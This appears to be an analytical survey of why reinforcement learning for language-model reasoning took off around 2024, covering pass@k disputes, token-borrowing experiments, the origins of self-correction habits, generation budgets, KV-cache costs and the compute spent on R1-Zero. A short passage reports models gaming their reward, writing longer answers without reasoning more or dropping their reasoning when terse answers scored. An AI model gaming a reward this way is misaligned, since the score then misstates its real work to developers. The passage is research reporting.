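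When k is large, a model can also find the right answer by luck. A program that guessed blindly among the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. But guessing does not explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems by hand, and of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, five had at least one answer with correct reasoning. Base models also overtook their RL-trained versions in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes every test by chance.

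Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that guessing explains much of the base model's catching up on the hardest mathematics. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. There were too many long solutions to read by hand, so they had a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 check each one several times, and they reviewed some of its verdicts. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, a public recipe. The base model still caught up when only the answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts.

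Their theoretical argument explains how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. It assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning gets the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of a model's rollouts are soundly reasoned. The mean reward is then 0.26, and under DeepSeek's scoring rule the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favors sound reasoning, even though some flawed rollouts also earn rewards. If a common mistake led to the right answer more often than sound reasoning did, training would favor the mistake.

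This reply narrows the original claim without overturning it. The advantage was less apparent on easier tests, where the base model already solved the problems within a few tries, and it disappeared on Minerva, which has many physics problems unlike those in the training data. The judge may also have graded base models more harshly, since their solutions sometimes skip steps. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, reasoning on unseen problems improved within the first 20 training steps. Such a fast change looks more like the model using abilities it already had than learning new ones from scratch.

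Longer training may go further. Wen and colleagues describe two studies of it. ProRL, which trained for much longer than usual, reported reasoning patterns that the base model had not shown, although it also found some loss in pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration began. AceReason-Nemotron reported significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent lead on recent programming problems. These results are evidence against the view that the base model's ability sets a fixed limit. They also agree with what Zhang, Neubig and Yue found at the edge of a small model's competence.

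### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base imitate particular features of a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and measured how much of the improvement came with each feature. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

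The two models differed visibly. The trained one nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model. To find out which differences mattered, the researchers had the two models write answers together:

1. Both models receive the same problem and the same text so far.
2. Each ranks the possible next tokens.
3. If their top choices agree, the base model writes the next token by its usual random sampling.
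4. If their top choices differ, the trained model's top choice goes into the answer.
5. Both models continue from the new text.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%. The share of the gain recovered is

$$\frac{18.44-10.00}{19.32-10.00}\approx 90.5\%$$

The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four percent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and each of these changed what the base model wrote next. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own and almost as long as the trained model's.

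The first token borrowed from the trained model was always "Alright", so the researchers made the base model start with that word and generate the rest itself, which recovered 35% of the gain. In another version, they kept the opening and, wherever the two models disagreed, used the base model's top choice instead of a random sample. This helped only a little more, so most of the remaining benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

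| What the base model did | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote normally | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Started with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, with its own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Used the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Wrote "Wait" at places set by a rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The rule in the fifth row inserted "Wait" when the base model was about to write a section heading right after a formula, where the trained model often paused. Accuracy fell by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and pass@1 fell to 6.3%. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word nearly that often. Forcing "Wait" after an opening "Alright" reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

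These results refute the simple idea that words like "Wait" cause the improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, opening and pause words made up less than 3% of the borrowed text changes, while ordinary changes of wording made up about three-quarters. A pause seems to help when there is something to reconsider, but a fixed rule inserts one even when there isn't. That would also explain why "Wait" worked in Essential AI's experiment, where it always followed a chain of thought that contained an error.

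These results are compatible with the broader claim about habits. Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with whole solutions that showed when to give up on an attempt and what to try next. A habit in this sense includes judging when to use it, and a rule for inserting a word does not supply that judgment. But the experiment cannot show that checking accounts for most of the gain either, because many important choices may concern ordinary mathematics. The researchers also tested the opening word and the "Wait" rules on only one 4-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, so the exact share of the gain due to "Alright" is uncertain. The main result is better supported, because borrowing tokens recovered at least 86% of the gain on MATH problems for all three pairs of models they tried, including a Llama pair.

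The study also bears on the dispute over pass@k. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination, which took only the trained model's choices, solved 67.5%. Training had evidently taught the model useful choices but made its answers less varied, and the combination kept more of the variety. A trained model's pass@k can therefore understate the useful things it learned in training.

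### Elicitation, creation and the timing

Training can elicit an ability a base model already has or create one it lacked. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. If a base model reasons its way to a solution once in 100 attempts and training raises that to 80 in 100, it is fair to call that elicitation. If the original rate was one in a billion, the model lacked the ability for practical purposes, because no training run would have sampled such a solution.

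Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, offer the most detailed evidence for elicitation. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' answers into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that made it produce that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers, while the reasoning model only decided which adjustment to apply and when.

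For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gain on average while adjusting only 5–12% of the tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it recovered 11%. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, and that distillation adds new ones. They had fitted the adjustments to reproduce the reasoning model's own next tokens, so some of that model's knowledge may have leaked in. But the same fitting had little success with the distilled models, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

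*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a pattern in a base model's internal activity that triggers backtracking when researchers add it to a reasoning model, but not when they add it to the base model itself. Further training apparently teaches the model to use this existing pattern for backtracking. This suggests something between eliciting an existing ability and creating a new one, though the choice between those labels is partly a matter of wording.

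The explanation of the timing requires only that useful habits were common enough in the base model for training to find and reward them. This is a weaker form of elicitation than Yue and colleagues' claim that the trained model can do nothing the base model could not, because it allows training to build new abilities on existing habits. The explanation would fail if reinforcement learning could easily create the habits from nothing, because the base models of 2023 would then have worked just as well. Llama's weak results without priming are evidence against that, at least for a small model and a short run.

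Even complete proof that reinforcement learning elicits checking and backtracking already present in base models would not explain why it succeeded only from 2024. The base models of 2022 may have had the same abilities. The explanation also requires these habits to have become common in base models only shortly before o1.

### Where the habits came from and when

Ordinary web text is one source of checking and backtracking in base models. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to see so much explicit self-reflection in models trained mainly on natural web data. But Gandhi and colleagues found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even in mathematical web pages, after searching 200,000 documents from each of two collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath. People usually publish the solution that worked and leave out their failed attempts.

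A small amount of text showing the four habits can greatly increase how much a model improves under reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3. They selected documents that showed the habits and used a Qwen model to rewrite each one as a question, a train of thought and an answer. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama matched Qwen. A control version trained on the same amount of text, rewritten by the same model but chosen to lack the habits, improved little. The improvement therefore came from the habits in the text, and neither the extra mathematics nor the question-and-answer format was enough to produce it.

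Text written by other models is the second likely source, and it would fit the date best. DeepSeek's web data contained such text, and Qwen's developers deliberately included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why Qwen models answer so readily without a template. The effect of the opening word "Alright" may be another sign of model-written text. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that in models trained on a mixture of ordinary and R1-style solutions, starting with "Okay" or "Alright" triggers backtracking, longer answers and more checking. The base model in the token-borrowing experiment may have learned the same association, in which case the word steers it toward the more careful text it saw in training. None of this measures how much model-written text contributed, and nobody has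 published a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained without it.

The date is the weakest part of the case. Essential AI reports reflection across mathematics, code and logic after as few as 198 billion tokens of pretraining, in the 7-billion-parameter model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and some 300 billion tokens, took nearly forty times as many in 2020. If earlier models lacked the first signs of self-correction, a shortage of computing power for pretraining therefore can't be the reason. The content of their training text might be, but OLMo-2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 can't settle this because they all date from 2024 or later. Running the same tests on base models from 2020 to 2023, with prompts that suit each model, would show whether the habits were missing.

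The way developers prepared their models may also have caused some of the delay. They usually fine-tuned a model on human-written answers before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that such answers often omit reflection and verification, which can stop a model from finding better ways to reason, and this was one reason to train R1-Zero directly from the base model. A laboratory that recognized the problem in 2023 could have had people write 1,000 examples with the mistakes and second attempts left in. If the priming result carried over to the models of that time, developers lacked only the knowledge of what to put in the examples. But Llama-3.2-3B already had the arithmetic ability of a late-2024 model when it began to backtrack, and an older model might have replaced one error with another.

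## Longer context and longer answers

Checking a result or starting again takes tokens. If a developer stops every answer after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, a model that does either on a hard problem may run out of room before it states a result, and the checking program then has nothing to reward. This gives a third explanation of the timing:

1. On hard problems, checking and retrying pay off only if the model has room for several attempts.
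2. Before 2024, training runs left too little room for that.
3. Training therefore favored short, direct answers, and long reasoning like that of o1 and R1 could not develop until developers raised the limit.

Suppose one attempt at a competition problem, including a check, takes 1,500 tokens and succeeds 15% of the time. Suppose also that the model always recognizes a correct result and otherwise tries again.

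| Generation budget (tokens) | Complete attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,048 | 1 | 15% |
| 8,192 | 5 | 56% |
| 32,768 | 21 | 97% |

Real models gain less than this, because their checks are unreliable and a second attempt often repeats the first one's mistake. The number of tokens a model needs also depends on the problem. An attempt at Countdown fits on one line, so Gandhi and colleagues could see backtracking become more common with a limit of only 1,024 tokens.

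A tight limit on answer length can also harm training. As Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of R1 replications, an answer that runs over the limit scores zero even if its reasoning was sound. If other answers in its group finish and are correct, training makes that way of reasoning less likely.

### What models could read and write

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both the question and the answer. The generation budget is the part of the window that a developer lets the model fill with an answer, and it is often far smaller than the full window. The table includes DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning in early 2024.

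| Model | Date | Context window | Limit on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | within the window |
| GPT-J, used in STaR | 2021 | 2,048 | within the window |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 or 32,768 | within the window |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 4,096 | within the window |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 4,096 |
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | 4,096 | 1,024 in training |
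| o1-preview | September 2024 | 128,000 | 32,768 |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 128,000 | 32,768, later 65,536 in training |

At least the leading companies had long context windows well before o1. OpenAI offered a 32,768-token version of GPT-4 eighteen months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude could take in 100,000 tokens by May 2023. Developers built these windows mainly for reading long inputs. GPT-4 Turbo could accept a book as input but wrote at most 4,096 tokens in reply. There is no public record of anyone at the time using such a window for long answers in reinforcement learning.

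The change is clearest at DeepSeek, which used the same group-based algorithm for DeepSeekMath and R1-Zero but raised the limit on an answer from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 within a year. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the limit, because the base model also grew from 7 billion parameters to 671 billion, and R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules instead of a learned model.

### Why long answers were expensive

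For each new token, a model consults what it has stored about all the earlier ones. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "key" and "value" vectors that every layer of the network keeps for every token. Its size is

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where a head is one of several parallel units in a layer that look back at earlier text. GPT-3 had 96 layers and 96 heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that makes about 4.7 megabytes for every token. Later designs need much less, as the same kind of calculation shows. GPT-3 could not actually handle 32,768 tokens, so its last entry is hypothetical.

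| Model | Memory per token | Answer of 2,048 tokens | Answer of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 4.7 MB | 9.7 GB | 155 GB |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 0.33 MB | 0.67 GB | 10.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.07 MB | 0.14 GB | 2.3 GB |

A group of 16 long rollouts would fill the memory of about 31 processors with GPT-3's design, but less than half of one with DeepSeek-V3's, assuming 80 gigabytes per processor and not counting the model itself.

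Most of the saving comes from changes to attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens. In multi-query attention (2019), all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention (2023), used in Llama 3, is a compromise in which small groups of heads share a set. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in mid-2024, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI notes that this saves memory without the quality loss of the other two methods, but requires more arithmetic. Attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the network at around 5,000 tokens of context in DeepSeek-V3, compared with around 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

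Software helped too. Older systems often reserved enough memory for the longest answer a model might write. vLLM, a free program released in 2023, allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, so a processor can hold many more answers at once. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's rollouts with vLLM and added speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor drafts a few tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, speculative decoding greatly shortened the wait for the longest answers.

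That wait matters because a training step cannot start until the slowest rollout is finished. At 50 tokens per second, Erdil's figure for R1's speed in public use, a 4,000-token answer takes 80 seconds and a 32,768-token answer takes 11 minutes. If each of 8,000 steps had to wait for one full-length answer, the waiting alone would take about two months. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, which would cut that waiting to under four days. Even with modern software, generation takes around 80% of training time, according to *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia.

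Lower costs fit the date of the breakthrough better than longer context windows do, since grouped-query attention, vLLM and latent attention all arrived in 2023 or 2024. Cost is a weaker explanation for a rich company like OpenAI, which could have paid for long rollouts earlier if it had expected them to work.

### What happened when developers raised the limit

R1-Zero's training run is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the length limit. DeepSeek capped the model's answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. The score and the average answer length both jumped when the limit rose, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to the new limit.

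The timing supports that reading, because the other scheduled changes came at other steps. DeepSeek replaced the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that keeps training from drifting too far, every 400 steps, so the nearest replacements came at steps 8,000 and 8,400. The run made 1.6 passes through the training questions, so the second pass began near step 6,500.

It is more surprising that the old limit was holding the model back at all. Erdil estimated from the January paper's charts that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 near its end, a quarter of what the limit allowed. But the longest answers can be much longer than the average, and they tend to be on the hardest problems. If a model needs 40,000 tokens to solve such a problem, it can earn a reward only under the new limit.

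Still, DeepSeek did not run a parallel version with the limit kept at 32,768 tokens. Longer answers also use more computing power per step, which may explain part of the jump. And if DeepSeek also tested the model under the new limit, part of the improvement did not come from learning, because answers that used to be cut off could now finish.

The jump was also small compared with the earlier gains. The charts in the January version end at about 8,000 steps, so its score of 71.0% on AIME 2024 probably dates from before the change, while the revised paper's 77.9% covers the full 10,400 steps. If so, the model gained about 55 points under the lower limit and at most 7 after it. R1 itself did not need the higher limit in its first stage of reinforcement learning, which went back to 32,768 tokens, although it was helped by starting from examples based on R1-Zero's reasoning.

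Moonshot emphasized length more than DeepSeek did. It trained Kimi k1.5 with a context of up to 128,000 tokens and reported that scores on hard problems kept improving as the context grew. To keep long answers from holding up the rest, it gave each rollout a fixed allowance of tokens per round and saved unfinished answers to continue in the next. Moonshot also found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning longer. But accuracy, length and computing power rose together in these runs, so it is unclear from them how much of the gain came from length.

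Other developers raised the limit in stages to save money. In early 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from a distilled version of R1. They estimated that copying R1's setup, with at least 32,000 tokens of context and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 processor-hours even for a model of that size. Starting from the distilled model and raising the limit gradually took 3,800 processor-hours. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, which describes a later model by the same team, reports that DeepScaleR's score on AIME 2024 reached 33% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 38% with 16,000 and 43% with 24,000. The team's programming model, DeepCoder-14B, improved from 54% to 58% on a coding test when the limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

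In the Nvidia study, Chen and colleagues started from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model that scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, its score first fell as the model learned to compress its reasoning, then took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover to about 55%. With 16,000 tokens, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and the score rose to 62%.

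The length limit seems to have been holding learning back, but when both teams raised it, they also went from sampling 8 answers per problem to 16. The model description *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* gives these numbers for DeepScaleR. On a problem that a model solves 10% of the time, going from 8 to 16 answers raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 57% to 81%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the fuller training signal that the extra answers provided.

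Starting with a longer limit did not help either. When Chen and colleagues began at 24,000 tokens, the model barely improved and training took much longer. The version that began at 8,000 eventually did best. Perhaps the short limit first trained the model to stop wasting tokens, so it later used the longer limit well. Both teams also began with distilled models that had already learned long reasoning from R1, so their results apply to models that can already reason at length.

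### Why rewards for correct answers lengthen them

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, although nobody rewarded it for writing more. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen, using a task simple enough to analyze exactly. The model sees a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. For +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 the answer is −1. A short solution states the answer immediately, while a long one writes the running product after each number: +1, −1, +1, +1, −1.

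Each step of the long solution is easy to learn. Learning to give the answer directly is believed to take an impractical amount of data when the row is long, so a model that tries it is effectively guessing. The researchers pretrained small models on a mixture in which a share $p$ of the solutions were long. The trained models wrote long solutions with probability $p$ and short ones otherwise. Nearly all of the long solutions were correct, compared with half of the short ones.

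Now apply STaR's method, which keeps the correct answers and trains on them. Suppose 5% of the solutions are long. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are long and all of them are correct, while 950 are short and 475 of those are correct. The new training set has 525 answers, of which 50, or 9.5%, are long. In general, the share after one round is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

and the odds of a long solution, $p/(1-p)$, double each time.

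| Round | Share of long solutions | Accuracy when sampling at random | Accuracy when always taking the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |

After writing a first number that fits the long solution, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping once $p$ exceeds 1/3, which is why the last column jumps. A steady underlying process can therefore produce a sudden improvement in the score.

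Experiments matched this account. When a quarter of the solutions for rows of 50 numbers were long, small transformers still performed at chance after about ten million pretraining examples. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction of that many examples, while their answers grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern when a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned school word problems from data in which only 5% of the solutions included the reasoning.

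When reinforcement learning on parity started too early in pretraining, answers could grow longer without becoming correct. In the hardest version of a multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and 10% long solutions, pretraining never taught the model the long method, and reinforcement learning could not make up for this.

If long answers are correct with probability $q_L$ and short ones with probability $q_S$, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a long answer by $q_L/q_S$. In the parity task, $q_L$ is 1 and $q_S$ is 0.5, so the odds double each round. But if the generation budget is 40 tokens and the row has 50 numbers, every long solution is cut off. Then $q_L$ is zero, and the long method disappears from the training set after one round. Under this kind of filtering, a budget slightly too small for the useful method is as bad as a tiny one.

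The ratio can also fall below one for reasons unrelated to the limit. A weak model that loses track halfway through a long solution may have $q_L = 10\%$ and $q_S = 20\%$. Training then halves the odds of a long answer at each round, whatever the limit. The example shows why answers should get longer in some runs and shorter in others, although real answers do not divide neatly into two kinds, and few long solutions to competition problems are as reliable as a running product.

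### When longer answers are no better

Longer answers and better accuracy do not always go together. *Logic-RL* (2025) compared two training runs on logic puzzles. In one, accuracy improved while answers became shorter, and in the other, answers became longer with no gain in accuracy. It concluded that longer answers are probably a by-product of training, not a cause of better reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with DeepSeek's algorithm to answer questions about sound almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning, because terse answers were enough to earn the reward. Under a different reward scheme with no length penalty, answers grew unmanageably long without a matching improvement in correctness.

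Rewarding a model directly for length works badly. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of encouraging longer answers during training. All of them lengthened the answers, but all except one appeared to hurt performance. The model evidently found ways to write more without reasoning more. Developers had seen a milder form of this problem before. Lambert recalls that early training on human preferences made answers longer but improved ratings only marginally. A laboratory in 2023 therefore had some reason to treat longer answers as a fault to correct.

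Length also rises when a model is stuck. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models often write almost to the length limit on problems they cannot solve. As with self-reflection, wrong answers can therefore be longer than right ones even for a model that benefits from thinking longer, so average length is a poor measure of progress.

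These findings refute the idea that length by itself improves reasoning, but not the argument about budgets, which only requires that some useful reasoning is long. Logic puzzles may need less reasoning than olympiad problems, and a model that reaches the answer in fewer steps does not need a higher limit.

### A separate cause or a condition for the others

Training generally still works today when researchers impose short token budgets, which suggests that short budgets were not the whole obstacle. *PAEC* (2026) describes runs with a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of the answers at first and fewer as the model adapted. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reduced the limit from 20,480 tokens to 4,096, and DeepSeek's algorithm still improved the model, though gradually. A rival method that taught the model to write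 less brought faster improvement at first, because more answers fitted within the limit, but then levelled off at lower scores on competition problems, so shortening answers too much was harmful even within a small budget.

Very large token limits do not seem necessary either. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes one replication with a 24,000-token limit, where answers settled at about 9,000 tokens, and another with a 16,000-token limit, where they settled at about 5,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning in its standard setup and forced the model to conclude at the limit, because runaway length made training unstable. By these figures, DeepSeekMath's 1,024 tokens would have been a serious handicap on competition problems, but GPT-4's longer context window was already more than enough in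 2023.

One way to soften a tight limit is to leave cut-off answers out of the training update, so that the model is not penalized for them. DeepCoder did this and found that a model trained with a 32,000-token limit could make use of 64,000 tokens afterwards. Skywork-OR1, another replication, found no benefit from the same step in its later stages. The step needs no new technology, and a laboratory could have tried it in 2023.

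Allowing longer answers did not help models that couldn't use the extra length. DeepSeek's small models filled it with repetition, and Llama needed examples of backtracking before longer answers helped it. The generation budget is therefore better seen as a condition for the other causes than as a separate cause. It limits the length of an answer, which matters only once a model reasons well enough to reach that limit. R1-Zero made most of its progress before DeepSeek raised the limit.

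This also helps explain the short token budgets of 2022 and 2023. If the models of the time gained little from writing more, developers had no reason to allow longer answers, and so could not discover when that changed. Small budgets remain a possible reason for part of the delay. Training a base model from 2023 by reinforcement learning with 32,000 tokens per answer would show how much they mattered, but nobody appears to have done this. The test would also have to hold computing power fixed, because longer answers can use more of it. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, and R1-Zero sampled 16 of up to 32,768, so the maximum number of tokens per question rose eightfold.

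## More computing power for reinforcement learning

Longer answers use more computing power, so some of the gains that followed a higher length limit may really be gains from compute. The case for compute as the missing ingredient has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning gradually, so a short run gains little.
2. Before 2024, developers ran only short ones.
3. Large gains therefore appeared only when developers spent far more on a single run.

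*DeepSeek-R1* breaks down R1-Zero's accuracy on the MATH dataset by difficulty during training. On the three easiest levels, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over the course of training. A researcher who tested only on easy problems would have seen progress stop early and had little reason to continue training.

The model's vocabulary also changed late. Words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek raised the length limit at about that time, so more training may not be the only cause of that last increase.

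### What R1-Zero's training cost

DeepSeek's published settings are enough to estimate how much computing power the run took. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question:

$$10{,}400 \times 32 \times 16 = 5{,}324{,}800 \text{ rollouts}$$

The average length of a rollout is less certain. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated about 4,000 tokens from the January charts, but answers grew longer again after the limit rose. In the examples that DeepSeek later generated for fine-tuning R1, mathematics answers averaged about 6,100 tokens and programming answers about 7,400, so assuming an average of 8,000 tokens is fairly generous.

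DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Erdil's method counts eight operations per parameter per token, four to generate the token and four to learn from it. This leaves out smaller items, such as running the reference model. The total is

$$5.32 \times 10^6 \times 8{,}000 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 8 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

Pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{24}$, so reinforcement learning added less than one percent under any plausible average length.

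| Average answer | Tokens generated | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 85 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 0.8% |

In January 2025, Epoch AI published a much higher estimate of $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about a fifth of the operations used in pretraining. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many questions and answers it used per step, so Erdil took both numbers from its earlier DeepSeekMath project, which gave 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers per step. DeepSeek actually used 512 answers per step, fewer by a factor of 128. Erdil named these settings as the biggest source of uncertainty, but the error he gave as an example was only a factor of two.

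The mistake may come from the ambiguous term "batch size", which in *DeepSeek-R1* means the number of answers in a step, not the number of questions. If the 1,024 in the earlier project was also the number of answers, Erdil's estimate was 64 times too high, and the corrected estimate is about $10^{22}$ operations, close to the figure above.

Reinforcement learning made up a larger share of the computing when measured in processor time. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero ran for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a type of Nvidia processor. This is about 101,000 processor-hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 processor-hours per trillion tokens for pretraining, or about 2.66 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero's run therefore took 3.8% as much processor time as pretraining.

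The share of processor time is so much higher because the processors were less busy. Running at full speed for 101,000 hours, they could have performed about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the run used about 2–7% of their capacity. In a later study of development costs, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of capacity and pretraining 15–35%. Waiting for long answers probably explains much of the loss. DeepSeek generated answers in 650 rounds averaging about 18 minutes each, and a single full-length answer could take 11 of those minutes.

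Erdil had thought utilization as low as 5% was unrealistic, and this error partly cancelled out the first. He estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported $294,000, which covers R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1.

### Whether developers could have paid for it earlier

A run of this size was affordable years before o1. GPT-3's pretraining in 2020 took about 25 times as many operations as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. GPT-3 uses nearly five times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, so training it on the same 43 billion tokens of rollouts would have taken about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a fifth of its own pretraining. GPT-3's answers would have had to be shorter, and older processors would have made the run more expensive, but a company that could pay for the pretraining could have paid for this too.

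Compute therefore does badly on the first test as an explanation for why the success began in 2024, because it was available earlier. There is, however, no public record of anyone using this much of it on reasoning before then.

Training a weaker base model with as much compute does not give the same result either. DeepSeek's run with Qwen2.5-32B-Base had about as many steps as R1-Zero's run and the same number of rollouts per step, and each token took about as much compute, but the model reached only 47.0% on AIME 2024. The average answer length may have differed between the runs, and only R1-Zero's run is known to have had its length limit raised to 65,536 tokens. Still, a difference in compute probably does not explain such a large difference in scores.

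One reply is that the cost of the final run leaves out the experiments that made it possible. DeepSeek's total excludes preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model, and presumably the failed attempts with smaller models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that companies use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. Someone starting in 2023 would not have known which method would work. At DeepSeek's cost per run, fifty failed full-size runs would have cost about $10 million, which OpenAI could have afforded but most university groups could not. Slower software for generating long answers would have raised the cost further.

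OpenAI's own budget is also unknown. In a 2025 article on how far reasoning models can scale, Epoch AI suggests that o1 is probably larger than R1, because it costs much more to run. It also mentions reports that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models since 2023. Because o1 came first, OpenAI may have spent far more to find a working method than DeepSeek, which already knew that success was possible.

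In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero's $202,000 is within that range. Amodei's figures are rough, and it is unclear whether he had particular models in mind, but a large laboratory could have afforded any of these sums in 2023.

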